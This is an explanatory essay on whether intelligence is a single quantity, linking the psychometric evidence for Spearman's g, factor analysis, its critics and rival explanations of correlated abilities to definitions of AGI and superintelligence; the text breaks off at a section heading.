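# Is intelligence one quantity? Human psychometrics, multiple-intelligence theories and the case for superhuman AI

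## Three meanings of "general intelligence" and why the AI risk debate mixes them

Psychologists and AI researchers use the term "general intelligence" for different things. Psychologists use it for whatever explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. AI researchers mostly use it for a machine's ability to do many kinds of intellectual work, rather than one job such as playing chess. The term matters to the debate about AI risk because many people who worry about that risk predict that machines will have more general intelligence than humans, and infer that humans would then struggle to control them.

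People who predict superhuman AI often describe intelligence as an amount. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared OpenAI's successive models to children at different stages of school, from a preschooler (GPT-2) to a smart high schooler (GPT-4). Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes both men and objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities.

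Others go further and deny that general intelligence exists. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* She thinks different problems call for different abilities, and no one type of intelligence can do everything. The philosopher Tim Crane holds a similar view in an interview by Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has used the point to object to the idea of superhuman AI, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have argued over it publicly. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two camps realists and pluralists. Realists hold that intelligence is a single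 universal capacity by which any two systems can be ranked. Pluralists hold that it is a collection of capacities, each tied to its own context, with no common measure.

The debate over whether intelligence is one quantity predates computers. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in classics also tended to do well in French, English, mathematics and even telling musical tones apart. He inferred that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", which leaves open whether there is one function or several. A year later the French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first modern intelligence test, thirty short tasks such as counting coins and remembering digits, meant at first for children with learning problems. Legg and Hutter (2007) review this history in *Universal Intelligence* before defining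 intelligence for machines, and note that Binet's results predicted school performance well. In 1938 Louis Thurstone disagreed with Spearman and proposed seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number facility and spatial visualisation, though he later accepted that such abilities correlate. In the 1980s Howard Gardner proposed a set of separate intelligences, including musical and bodily ones, and Robert Sternberg divided intelligence into analytical, creative and practical kinds. Many psychologists have since settled on a hierarchy, with Spearman's general factor, which he called *g*, at the top and more specialised abilities below.

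### Athletic ability as a model

People who argue about whether intelligence is general may mean any of three things by "general". The first is shared variation, which means that individuals who do better on one task tend to do better on others. The second is a single mechanism, one process inside a mind that produces its performance on many tasks. The third is breadth, which is competence at many kinds of task, whatever the cause. Athletic ability is a useful model because the three are obviously different there.

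Among ordinary adults, good sprinters tend to be good jumpers, which is an example of shared variation. The whole study of *g* rests on the statistics used to measure how strong such tendencies are. Suppose five people jump 180, 200, 220, 240 and 260 centimetres and run, in the same order, at 5, 7, 6, 8 and 9 metres per second. The average jump is 220 centimetres. The *variance* measures how spread out the jumps are. It is the average of the squared distances from 220, which is 800. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, here about 28 centimetres, and is roughly a typical distance from the average. For running speed, the variance is 2 and the standard deviation about 1.4.

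*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To calculate it, we multiply each person's difference from the average jump by their difference from the average speed, then average the five products to get 36. Dividing by the product of the two standard deviations, 40, gives a correlation of 0.9. Correlations run from -1 (the better the jumper, the worse the runner, without exception) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, here 81 percent. Correlations between real mental tests are mostly weaker. In Spearman's data, classics and French correlated at 0.83, and music and pitch discrimination at 0.40.

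Adding a metre to every jump would leave the correlation at exactly 0.9, because correlation doesn't depend on how good anyone is. It does depend on differences between people, so if all five had jumped exactly 220 centimetres, there would be no correlation to calculate, however much their bodies had in common.

Athletic ability has no single mechanism, in the sense of one organ that produces a person's sprinting, jumping and throwing. Muscles, tendons, lungs, limb length, body weight and practice all contribute, in different proportions for different events.

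A decathlete has breadth because she is good at ten events. An observer can establish this by watching her compete, without examining her body or knowing whether running and jumping ability are correlated in the population she comes from.

### How the senses come apart

Abilities can be strongly correlated across a population even if no individual has a single mechanism behind them all. People who train usually work on their legs, lungs and technique together, while people who don't train neglect all three. That alone would make scores in many athletic events correlate, and a statistician could summarise the correlations with one "general athletic factor", even though no single part of the body corresponds to it. Likewise, *g* can summarise the correlations between test scores without corresponding to a single mechanism in any individual. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li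 and Smart, 2024) relays a standard criticism of factor analysis, the method psychologists use to extract *g* from test scores. Factor analysis can show that a common cause is one possible explanation of the correlations, but it cannot rule out other causal structures that would produce the same correlations. The paper notes that one way to accept this criticism is to treat *g* only as shorthand for the correlations.

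Abilities can also be correlated across a group without anyone in it being good at many things. Among toddlers, the better runners may well be the better jumpers, but all of them do both badly. A single mechanism doesn't guarantee breadth either. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied largely on one procedure, brute-force search through possible moves, and could only play chess.

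The most important case for AI is a system that can do many kinds of work without having a single underlying ability. If ten specialists could enter the decathlon as one competitor, they would beat every human decathlete, even if the sprinter and the shot-putter had nothing in common. A computer system could similarly consist of a thousand programs, each trained for one kind of work, and another program that passes each request to the right one. The system would be extremely general in what it could do, but little inside it would deserve the name "general intelligence", unless we gave that name to the program that routes the requests.

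### What the definitions used in AI measure

The best-known definition of superintelligence is a definition of breadth. For Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", with scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among his examples. He leaves the construction open: a digital computer would qualify, and so would an ensemble of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a similar formula, which AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes: an intellect that far outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The phrase about domains is there to exclude systems like chess programs. A glossary entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared, is more explicit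 still. It grades machine performance separately in each domain, from subhuman to optimal, and reserves "superintelligence" for a system that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in all of them. (Optimal play is enough at noughts and crosses, where nobody can do better than a draw against a competent opponent.)

The word "intellect" in Bostrom's definition might bring unity back in. His 1998 paper gives two reasons why companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. The first is about breadth, since they are worse than a single human brain at many things. One cannot, for instance, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The second is that they "are not intellects", which sounds like a demand for some kind of unity, though he doesn't say what kind. The 2014 book is more permissive and would allow a group like the ten specialists posing as a decathlete.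 It includes a category of collective superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across a wide range of general domains.

Legg and Hutter's definition is the most exact of those in wide use. They collected definitions from psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at this: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

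$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and μ an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or situation that sends the agent observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in E. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of 10 bits counts for about a thousandth and one of 20 bits for about a millionth. Some weighting is needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter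 favour simple ones to reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

This too is a measure of breadth. Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's internal workings. Deep Blue's expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. They therefore rank it below a crude learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and repeats that action nine times out of ten. They are much less sure where humans would rank. A human should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind. Nobody can calculate these rankings, because no program can compute K in general, so Υ is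 a definition rather than a usable test.

What the formula does produce is a single number, and it is easy to slide from there to the idea that it must measure a single thing. The decathlon has the same feature. Its scoring tables turn ten performances into one points total, which ranks athletes perfectly well, and two athletes can tie on points with quite different strengths. If the tables gave more weight to throwing, some of the rankings would change. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the question of how to weight performance in different areas is fundamental to any intelligence test. Oldenburg and colleagues treat the formula as a leading example of realism precisely because it presupposes that one can put all environments on a common scale. That seems right, but it is a commitment about scoring. It leaves open whether the agent with the high score has one mechanism or a thousand. (The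 theoretical agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's AIXI, does follow one procedure throughout, but no computer could run it.)

Most later definitions are still about breadth. OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind, defines AGI by capabilities rather than processes because, according to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, so little is known about the mechanisms inside many AI systems. The clearest exception among recent candidates is AI researcher Pei Wang's definition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares with Legg and Hutter's. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. This is closer to a claim about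 how a system works, but it doesn't require a single process to do all the adapting.

### Where the debate mixes them

When Gopnik says in the opening dispute that no single type of intelligence can do everything, she is rejecting general intelligence only in the sense of a single mechanism. That doesn't rule out a machine with many types of intelligence, so it is no argument against superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. It is also compatible with Spearman's correlations. Her case for trade-offs, as Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission versus truth* summarises it, concerns stages of life. Childhood suits exploration, adulthood gathering resources, and old age caregiving and teaching, and the capacities that serve one stage are in tension with those that serve the others. This could be true even if, among people of the same age, those who do better on one test tend to do better on another.

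The other camp makes the opposite mistake. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports an argument that AGI has already arrived. Its proponents point out that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check for general intelligence; "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". They add that we credit people with it on much weaker evidence than current AI systems have supplied. But weak evidence is enough for people because human scores on different tests correlate and nearly all humans share a basic range of abilities. Someone who can follow a novel and do algebra can very probably also learn a card game. We still have to ask whether a machine's good performance on some tasks is a similar guide to its performance on others. The argument from behaviour is sound for breadth that someone has tested directly.

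Aschenbrenner's comparison of models to schoolchildren raises the same difficulty. Human children acquire their abilities in a fairly regular order, so a high schooler can do almost everything a preschooler can, and much more. Calling a model a high schooler suggests that it has the same combination of abilities. But a model's average score may rise steadily for years without it acquiring that combination, just as a decathlete's total can rise because of the javelin alone.

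Unity is still relevant to AI risk. Oldenburg and colleagues connect realism with the fear of one superintelligent agent pursuing unified goals, and pluralism with worries about particular harms in particular settings, such as biased algorithms in criminal justice. The connection is looser than it seems, since a pluralist can still ask how dangerous a given system is to others, and a very broad patchwork of abilities might be very dangerous. But some predictions depend on more than breadth. In the system of a thousand separate programs, improving the chemistry program would not change the persuasion program. Anyone who expects a machine to improve at everything at once assumes that its abilities have a common source, or at least that what its builders do to improve one tends to improve the rest.

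## How a general factor is found in human test scores

To look for a general factor, psychologists give a *battery*, a set of different mental tests, to many people. The tests might ask them to define words, repeat digits backwards, copy patterns with coloured blocks and work out the rule behind a series of abstract figures. The psychologists put all the scores on the same scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average. Then they make a table of the correlations between every pair of tests, which has six correlations for four tests and 55 for eleven.

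If every correlation in the table is positive, psychologists say that the tests show a *positive manifold*. A general factor summarises such a table with one number per test and one number per person. The two common ways to calculate it give different answers.

### A worked example

Suppose that four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. One method looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, which statisticians call the *first principal component*. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise anyone could increase the variance by using bigger weights.) The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, one half. Adding up the raw scores would give a total with a variance of 10: each test contributes its own variance of 1, and each of the six pairs contributes twice its correlation, which is also 1. Weights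 of one half reduce this to a quarter, or 2.5. The four tests have a combined variance of 4, so the first principal component captures 62.5 percent of it. For *n* tests that all correlate at *r*, the formula is:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n} = \frac{1 + 3 \times 0.5}{4} = 62.5\%$$

The other method, factor analysis in the strict sense, starts from a hypothesis about where the scores come from. It treats each person's score on a test as the sum of two parts:

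$$\text{score} = \text{loading} \times g + \text{remainder}$$

Here *g* is the person's standing on a *common factor* that nobody observes directly. The remainder covers whatever affects that test alone, including luck on the day. The *loading* is the correlation between the test and the factor. If the remainders are unrelated to *g* and to each other, two tests can correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. If four tests have equal loadings and every pair correlates at 0.5, each loading must be the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. Squaring the loading gives the share of variance the factor explains, which here is 50 percent.

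The same table therefore gives 62.5 percent for the first component and 50 percent for the common factor. The component's figure is higher because it is built from the whole scores, including their remainders. Even if the four tests had nothing in common, the first component would still capture 25 percent of the variance, while a common factor would explain none. The gap shrinks as tests are added. If all the tests correlate at 0.5, the first component captures 55 percent with ten tests and 50.5 percent with a hundred. Reported figures of 62.5 percent for AI models and 50 percent for humans might come from two identical tables, if the first is for a component and the second for a common factor.

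When the loadings are unequal, the component also distorts the differences between tests. William Revelle's textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* shows this with an artificial table for six tests whose true loadings run from 0.9 down to 0.4. Factor analysis recovers all six loadings exactly and explains 45 percent of the variance. The first component explains 52 percent, but it gives the 0.9 test a loading of 0.88 and the 0.4 test a loading of 0.50. Widaman concludes in *Common Factor Analysis Versus Principal Component Analysis* that researchers who want to describe an underlying factor shouldn't use components at all. The choice of method has less effect on how people rank. Floyd (2009) cites work on 14 ways of scoring the general factor, which produced almost perfectly correlated scores.

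The last step is to give each person a score. If someone's four results are 1, 1, 0 and 2, the best estimate of her *g* is about 0.28 times their sum, which puts her 1.13 standard deviations above average. This is only an estimate because, as the mathematician Edwin Wilson pointed out in 1928, four tests give four equations with five unknowns, *g* and the four abilities specific to the tests. She may have a high *g*, or an average *g* and several unusually good specific abilities. If the model is right, estimates like hers correlate with the true factor at about 0.89 in this example. They also describe her only in relation to the other people who took the tests, so the same four results would earn a lower score in a more able group.

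### How much human test scores share

In the largest reanalysis of human data, the psychologist John Carroll examined the correlation tables of more than 400 twentieth-century studies, including some by researchers who had claimed not to find a general factor. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that Carroll found positive correlations among the tests in every study, and that a general component accounted for around 40 percent of the differences in performance, sometimes more. Most published figures for a varied battery fall between 40 and 50 percent. Some come from one of the two methods and some from the other, and all depend on which tests researchers choose and how varied the test-takers are, so a difference of a few percentage points between studies means little.

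*If you are good at one intelligence task...* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) covers 62 tasks, an unusually wide range. Of the 1,891 correlations between them, 98 percent were positive, and the 44 negative ones were close to zero. The average correlation was 0.41, and even the task least related to the rest had an average correlation of 0.18 with them. The first principal component captured 45 percent of the variance, about what the average correlation alone would predict, since 62 tests that all correlated at exactly 0.41 would give 42 percent. One weakness of the design is that most participants did only six or seven of the tasks, so each correlation comes from the minority who happened to do both tasks in the pair.

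Most of the early evidence came from Europe and North America, where schooling might have made abilities rise and fall together. Pluck and Cerone (2021), in *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, gave 11 tests to 217 adults in Ecuador. All 55 correlations were positive and large, and factor analysis produced a single factor. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, found existing data from non-industrialised countries on 97 samples, with 52,340 people in total. A single factor was enough for 71 of the samples. In 23 of the other 26, the analysis produced several correlated factors, which a second round reduced to one. The first factor explained an average of 45.9 percent of the variance, much as in Western samples, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points between samples.

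Thurstone thought *g* was a different thing in every battery, a sort of average of whatever abilities the test designers had included. Researchers can check this by giving several batteries to the same people, extracting a factor from each and seeing whether the factors agree. Wendy Johnson and colleagues did this in 2004 with data from a study of twins who had grown up apart and many of their relatives. The participants had taken 42 tests from three batteries, which different teams had designed with different theories in mind. The blogger Dalliard reports in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that all 861 correlations between the tests were positive and that the three *g* factors were statistically indistinguishable. In 2008 Johnson's team repeated the exercise with five batteries. Most of the correlations between the factors were 0.95 or higher, but those involving a battery of only abstract puzzles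 ranged from 0.79 to 0.96.

These correlations are between factors, after the model has removed the remainders. The total scores people receive on different IQ tests correlate less strongly, typically at around 0.8. Still, the factors from varied batteries don't differ noticeably, contrary to what Thurstone's objection implied. His objection does hold for narrow batteries, as the one with the abstract puzzles shows.

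### Thurstone, rotation and the hierarchy

Thurstone's second objection was that the general factor is only one of many equally accurate descriptions of the same table. Suppose two of our four tests are verbal and two are spatial, and that tests of the same kind correlate at 0.7 and tests of different kinds at 0.3. A single factor can't reproduce these correlations, but two can, and there is more than one way to choose them.

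| Test | General factor | Verbal-versus-spatial factor | Verbal factor | Spatial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Block patterns | 0.71 | -0.45 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Mental rotation | 0.71 | -0.45 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The first two columns of loadings are one solution and the last two are another. In either solution, the correlation between two tests is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. For vocabulary and block patterns, the first solution gives 0.71 × 0.71 - 0.45 × 0.45, and the second gives 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.18 × 0.82. Both come to about 0.3. The second solution has no general factor but is just as accurate. Statisticians call the change from one solution to the other a *rotation*, because it is equivalent to turning the axes of a graph on which the tests are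 points. There are infinitely many rotations, and the correlations alone don't determine which one is right.

Thurstone arrived at his seven primary abilities by a rule he called simple structure, which says that each test should load on as few factors as possible. In 1939 Spearman and Hans Eysenck answered that his data were also compatible with a general factor, as one would expect from the example.

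Simple structure also led back to the general factor. In the second solution, vocabulary still has a small loading on the spatial factor. Thurstone could remove such loadings by allowing the factors to correlate. Each test in our example then loads at 0.84 on its own factor and at zero on the other, but the verbal and spatial factors must correlate at 0.43 to account for the 0.3 correlation between tests of different kinds. The correlations between factors can themselves be factored, which yields *g* again at a higher level. Thurstone came to accept that intelligence might be a hierarchy of this kind.

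Most researchers today use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, divided intelligence into *fluid* ability, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and *crystallised* ability, which is acquired knowledge and the skill to use it. His student John Horn helped him add other broad abilities, including visual processing and speed. Carroll's reanalysis supported a structure with three levels, with abilities specific to particular tests at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and memory in the middle, and *g* at the top. In this model, someone who does well on a vocabulary test may have a high *g*, a particular strength in acquired knowledge, or just a large vocabulary. Although the model carries their names, Cattell and Horn never accepted that a general factor belonged at the top.

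The hierarchy gives a different figure for how much *g* explains. In the example with verbal and spatial tests, the first principal component explains 57.5 percent of the variance and the general factor in the table explains 50 percent. If *g* sits at the top of a hierarchy, with equal links to the two broad abilities, it explains only 30 percent, and the broad abilities explain another 40 percent independently of *g*. Some reported percentages are shares of only the variance that the tests have in common, which excludes everything specific to single tests. For example, Dalliard reports that in Carroll's analysis of 29 tests from the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, *g* accounted for 59 percent of the common variance and nine narrower factors together accounted for 41 percent. These figures would be considerably lower as percentages of the total variance.

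Researchers disagree about which tests come closest to *g*. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) write in *More than "just 1 g"?* that fluid reasoning is the broad ability most strongly connected to *g*, and that in some data the two can't be told apart. Among single tests, however, those of acquired knowledge often have the highest loadings. In Ecuador, Pluck and Cerone likewise found especially high loadings for tests of word knowledge, such as pronouncing words correctly. *g* therefore can't be assumed to be raw reasoning power, separate from what people have learned.

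### Is *g* a statistical myth?

The best-known attack on the whole procedure is *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi. It starts from a theorem of algebra. Whatever the tests measure, any table with only positive correlations has one component that captures more variance than any other, and every test loads positively on it. Shalizi compares finding a general factor in such a table to listing square numbers and then discovering that none of them is prime.

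Nobody in the dispute denies the theorem. Dalliard accepts it, and so does *The Issue of Power in the Identification of "g" with Lower-Order Factors*, a paper by researchers who work with these models, which adds that something other than a general factor may cause the positive correlations. The theorem applies only when the correlations are all positive, and no theorem guarantees that they will be. If people who were good with words had tended to be bad with shapes, factor analysis would have produced a factor that correlated positively with one ability and negatively with the other. Deary and colleagues therefore don't contradict the theorem when they reject the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that *g* is a necessary outcome of the statistical method.

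Shalizi argues that the size of the factor is no better evidence than its existence. He filled tables for five imaginary tests with random correlations between 0 and 1 and discarded the tables that were mathematically impossible. Across a thousand valid tables, a single factor explained 47 percent of the variance on average, about the usual figure for *g*. When he kept the correlations below 0.5, the average dropped to 29 percent. High correlations are therefore enough to produce a large share, but his result doesn't explain why real mental tests correlate highly. A large share was also misleading in research on real groups. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed studies that gave mental tests to small teams working together. The first factor explained 43 percent of the variance on average, yet none of the independent attempts to confirm a general group ability fully succeeded.

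Shalizi does have an explanation for the positive correlations: psychologists design tests to correlate. They accept a new test as a measure of intelligence only if it agrees with the old ones, so the positive manifold confirms nothing except their own selection. This is the weakest part of his essay, and Dalliard has good evidence against it. Several teams set out to measure separate abilities and ended up with a general factor anyway. The makers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded *g* as a statistical artefact, but all 29 of their tests correlated positively. A battery called the CAS was supposed to measure four distinct mental processes, and its general factor turned out to be indistinguishable from that of a later Woodcock-Johnson edition. Jean Piaget devised his tasks to study how children's thinking develops, with no interest in ranking them. When Lloyd Humphreys and colleagues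 gave 27 of these tasks to 150 children in 1985, all of them loaded on one factor, at between 0.32 and 0.80, and the total correlated highly with IQ. (The sample included an unusually large number of children with mild intellectual disabilities, which will have raised the correlations.)

The most serious counterexample came from J. P. Guilford, who believed there were as many as 160 separate abilities. In 1964 he reported that up to a quarter of the correlations in his data were indistinguishable from zero. But most of his subjects were university students, and selecting people for ability removes much of the variation that correlations depend on. In Shalizi's own simulations, keeping only people with high scores on one test reduced its correlation with another from 0.24 to 0.02. A later reanalysis of Guilford's data corrected for this and similar problems, and all the correlations became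 positive.

Some selection remains in the choice of tests. Dalliard dismisses Gardner's bodily intelligence, arguing that athletic and dancing skills have little intellectual content. That may be reasonable, but it means that the positive manifold is a finding about tasks that psychologists already regard as mental. *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (dynomight, 2021) found a similar pattern in a battery of physical tests taken by college students in Michigan, where most correlations were positive and none were negative.

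Shalizi's other main argument has held up much better. He simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 abilities each, all independent of one another. Each of 11 tests summed several hundred of these abilities, some from a shared pool of 500 and some used by no other test. Only three abilities were used in all 11 tests. Factor analysis still found a general factor that explained 48 percent of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96. The data also passed a standard check of whether one factor is enough, which real IQ tests fail. The simulated tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of abilities, an idea Shalizi takes from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who published it in 1916. Shalizi doesn't offer the simulation as a serious model of the mind, but as a counterexample it shows that a general factor doesn't imply a single mechanism.

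Independent abilities could produce almost the same *g* in different batteries, although Dalliard responds that they should have produced a different one in each, contrary to what Johnson and colleagues found. In Shalizi's simulation, the correlation between two tests depends, apart from chance, on how heavily each draws on the common pool of abilities, whether or not the tests are from the same battery. A second battery made in the same way would therefore have almost the same general factor. Johnson's result is evidence against each battery having its own *g*, but it is consistent with either one shared ability or a large shared pool of them.

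Dalliard is more convincing when he says that *g* doesn't need a single mechanism to be real. A person's height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, and people still differ in height. Shalizi's argument allows for this. He calls it a myth that the factor reveals anything beyond the positive correlations, but he grants that it describes those correlations well. He goes too far when he adds that nobody has made a case for *g* except from factor analysis. By 1998 the psychologist Arthur Jensen had filled most of a long book with evidence from genetics, brain physiology and reaction times, which has to be judged separately. On factor analysis itself, Dalliard and Shalizi disagree less than their titles suggest. Dalliard concludes that mental tests "truly share one or more sources of variance", which allows for many sources as well as one.

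## Rival explanations of why abilities correlate

Factor analysis can't show whether mental tests correlate because of one shared source or many, so psychologists explaining *g* have to propose a mechanism and look for other evidence. There are four main proposals. *g* may be a real property of the brain that affects every test. Tests may draw on overlapping sets of small, independent elements. A few attention processes may limit performance on nearly everything. Or abilities may start out unrelated and strengthen one another as a child grows up.

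van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, use two comparisons to explain what is at stake. Several cheap thermometers agree with each other because the temperature affects them all. An economic index, by contrast, summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause their success. If *g* is like the temperature, it explains the correlations between tests. If it is like the index, something else has to explain them.

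### One cause behind every test

Spearman thought of *g* as "mental energy", which *High-performing teams* explains as a metaphor for how efficiently the brain works overall. Later researchers looked for a property that was easier to measure. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) lists several candidates, including the speed of information processing, control over attention, the capacity of *working memory* (which holds and manipulates information for a few seconds), and the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Whatever the property is, people with more of it should do better on every test, and a test's loading should be higher the more the test depends on it. Anything that changed the property would change all the scores together. In the simplest version of the theory, abilities have no direct effect on one another.

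Nobody has found a property that fully accounts for *g*, as Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*. Their results make raw speed an unlikely candidate. They analysed the reaction times of 228 young adults on three tasks, each with easier and harder versions. In one task, people watched one, two or four boxes and pressed a key when a plus sign appeared in one of them. The researchers separated people's basic speed, which was common to every level of difficulty, from how much they slowed down as the tasks became harder. Basic speed was unrelated to *g*, while the slowing accounted for about a quarter of the differences in it.

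The theory could be true even without a good candidate for the cause, which may be something nobody can measure yet. But it still lacks a mechanism, and van der Maas and colleagues complain that after a century of research, nobody can say how *g* operates in the brain or how it develops.

### Overlapping samples of small elements

Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small mental elements, which he called bonds. Shalizi's simulation is based on this theory. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes the original version, in which a test is equally likely to draw on any of the bonds. That assumption makes it possible to calculate the correlation.

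Suppose there are *N* elements, and people differ in each of them independently, with a variance of 1. One test uses a random fraction *p*₁ of the elements, and the score is their sum. Variances of independent elements add up, so the variance of the scores is *p*₁*N*. A second test uses a fraction *p*₂ and has a variance of *p*₂*N*. The chance that both tests use any given element is *p*₁ × *p*₂, so they share about *p*₁*p*₂*N* elements. Only the shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together, and each contributes 1. Dividing by the two standard deviations, as in the example of the runners and jumpers, gives the correlation:

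$$r = \frac{p_1 p_2 N}{\sqrt{p_1 N}\,\sqrt{p_2 N}} = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

If there are 1,000 elements and each test uses a random half of them, any two tests share about 250 of their 500 elements and correlate at about 0.5, even though no general ability is involved.

The formula also shows why factor analysis can't distinguish this explanation from a single common factor. If there were a common factor, the correlation between two tests would be the product of their loadings. Here it is √*p*₁ times √*p*₂, so the tests correlate exactly as if each loaded at √*p* on a common factor. That apparent factor is each person's total across all the elements. Four tests that each use half the elements would reproduce the worked example in the previous section, including the loadings of 0.71.

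In Thomson's sampling model, the square of a test's loading is the fraction of the mind's elements that the test uses, so a test with a loading of 0.8 has to use 64 percent of them. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings. They also noted that some seemingly unrelated tests correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these observations are robust, and they think some overlap is hard to avoid because nobody seems able to construct a test that measures only one thing. According to Conway and colleagues, a more basic problem is that Thomson never said what the elements were. Random sampling also doesn't explain why verbal tests correlate more strongly with each other than with spatial tests.

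### Executive processes as a bottleneck

In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed *process overlap theory*, a sampling theory in which they specified the elements. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are *executive* processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, updating working memory and ignoring distractions. Most demanding tasks need several executive processes, but no single process is necessary for all these tasks.

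The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the elements combine. Thomson's elements simply add up, so a strength in one makes up for a weakness in any other. Kovacs and Conway allow this only among processes of the same kind. For a question about words, their model is roughly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{executive part succeeds}) \times P(\text{verbal part succeeds})$$

Each probability rises with the person's ability and falls with the difficulty of the question. Someone who has a 95 percent chance of understanding the words but only a 40 percent chance of keeping track of the problem will answer 38 percent of such questions correctly. A perfect vocabulary would raise this only to 40 percent. Weak executive processes limit performance on many kinds of tasks in this way, which is why scores on them correlate.

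Conway and colleagues used a simulation to check that the theory can produce *g*. They gave 1,000 simulated people 200 independent processes: 50 executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 for fluid reasoning. The average verbal or spatial question used 14 processes of its own kind and 6 executive ones, while the average reasoning question used 6 reasoning processes and 14 executive ones. The standard hierarchy, with *g* at the top, fitted the simulated scores very well, even though the simulation included no general ability. Reasoning was the broad ability most closely related to *g*, as it is in much real data.

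If there are several executive processes, each should account for its own share of *g*. In the simulation, tests of three of them (suppressing impulses, updating memory and switching between tasks) each accounted for about 16 percent. But when Conway and colleagues reanalysed three real datasets, updating predicted *g* strongly in all three, and the other two processes had no significant effect in any. They think this is because the tests fail to isolate single processes.

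Troche and colleagues' findings were worse for the theory. Selective attention, sustained attention and the speed of simple decisions were all related to *g*, but none explained any part of it that the others didn't. The three measures seemed to be connected to *g* through one thing they had in common. Controlling for them also barely changed the correlations between reasoning, memory and clerical speed. Troche and colleagues think it would be premature to reject the theory, because other executive processes might explain more.

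*The common factor of executive functions* (2024) found a single executive ability behind several tasks and concluded that it measured only how quickly people take in the information they need for a decision, which is different from how fast they react overall. That would make the bottleneck a single cause again. But the dependence could run the other way. *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions* (2026) relays the suggestion that speed tests themselves require executive processes, such as keeping the goal in mind. The dispute matters because Conway and colleagues accept that if all the executive processes were interchangeable, they could fairly be called one general ability.

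### Abilities that raise one another

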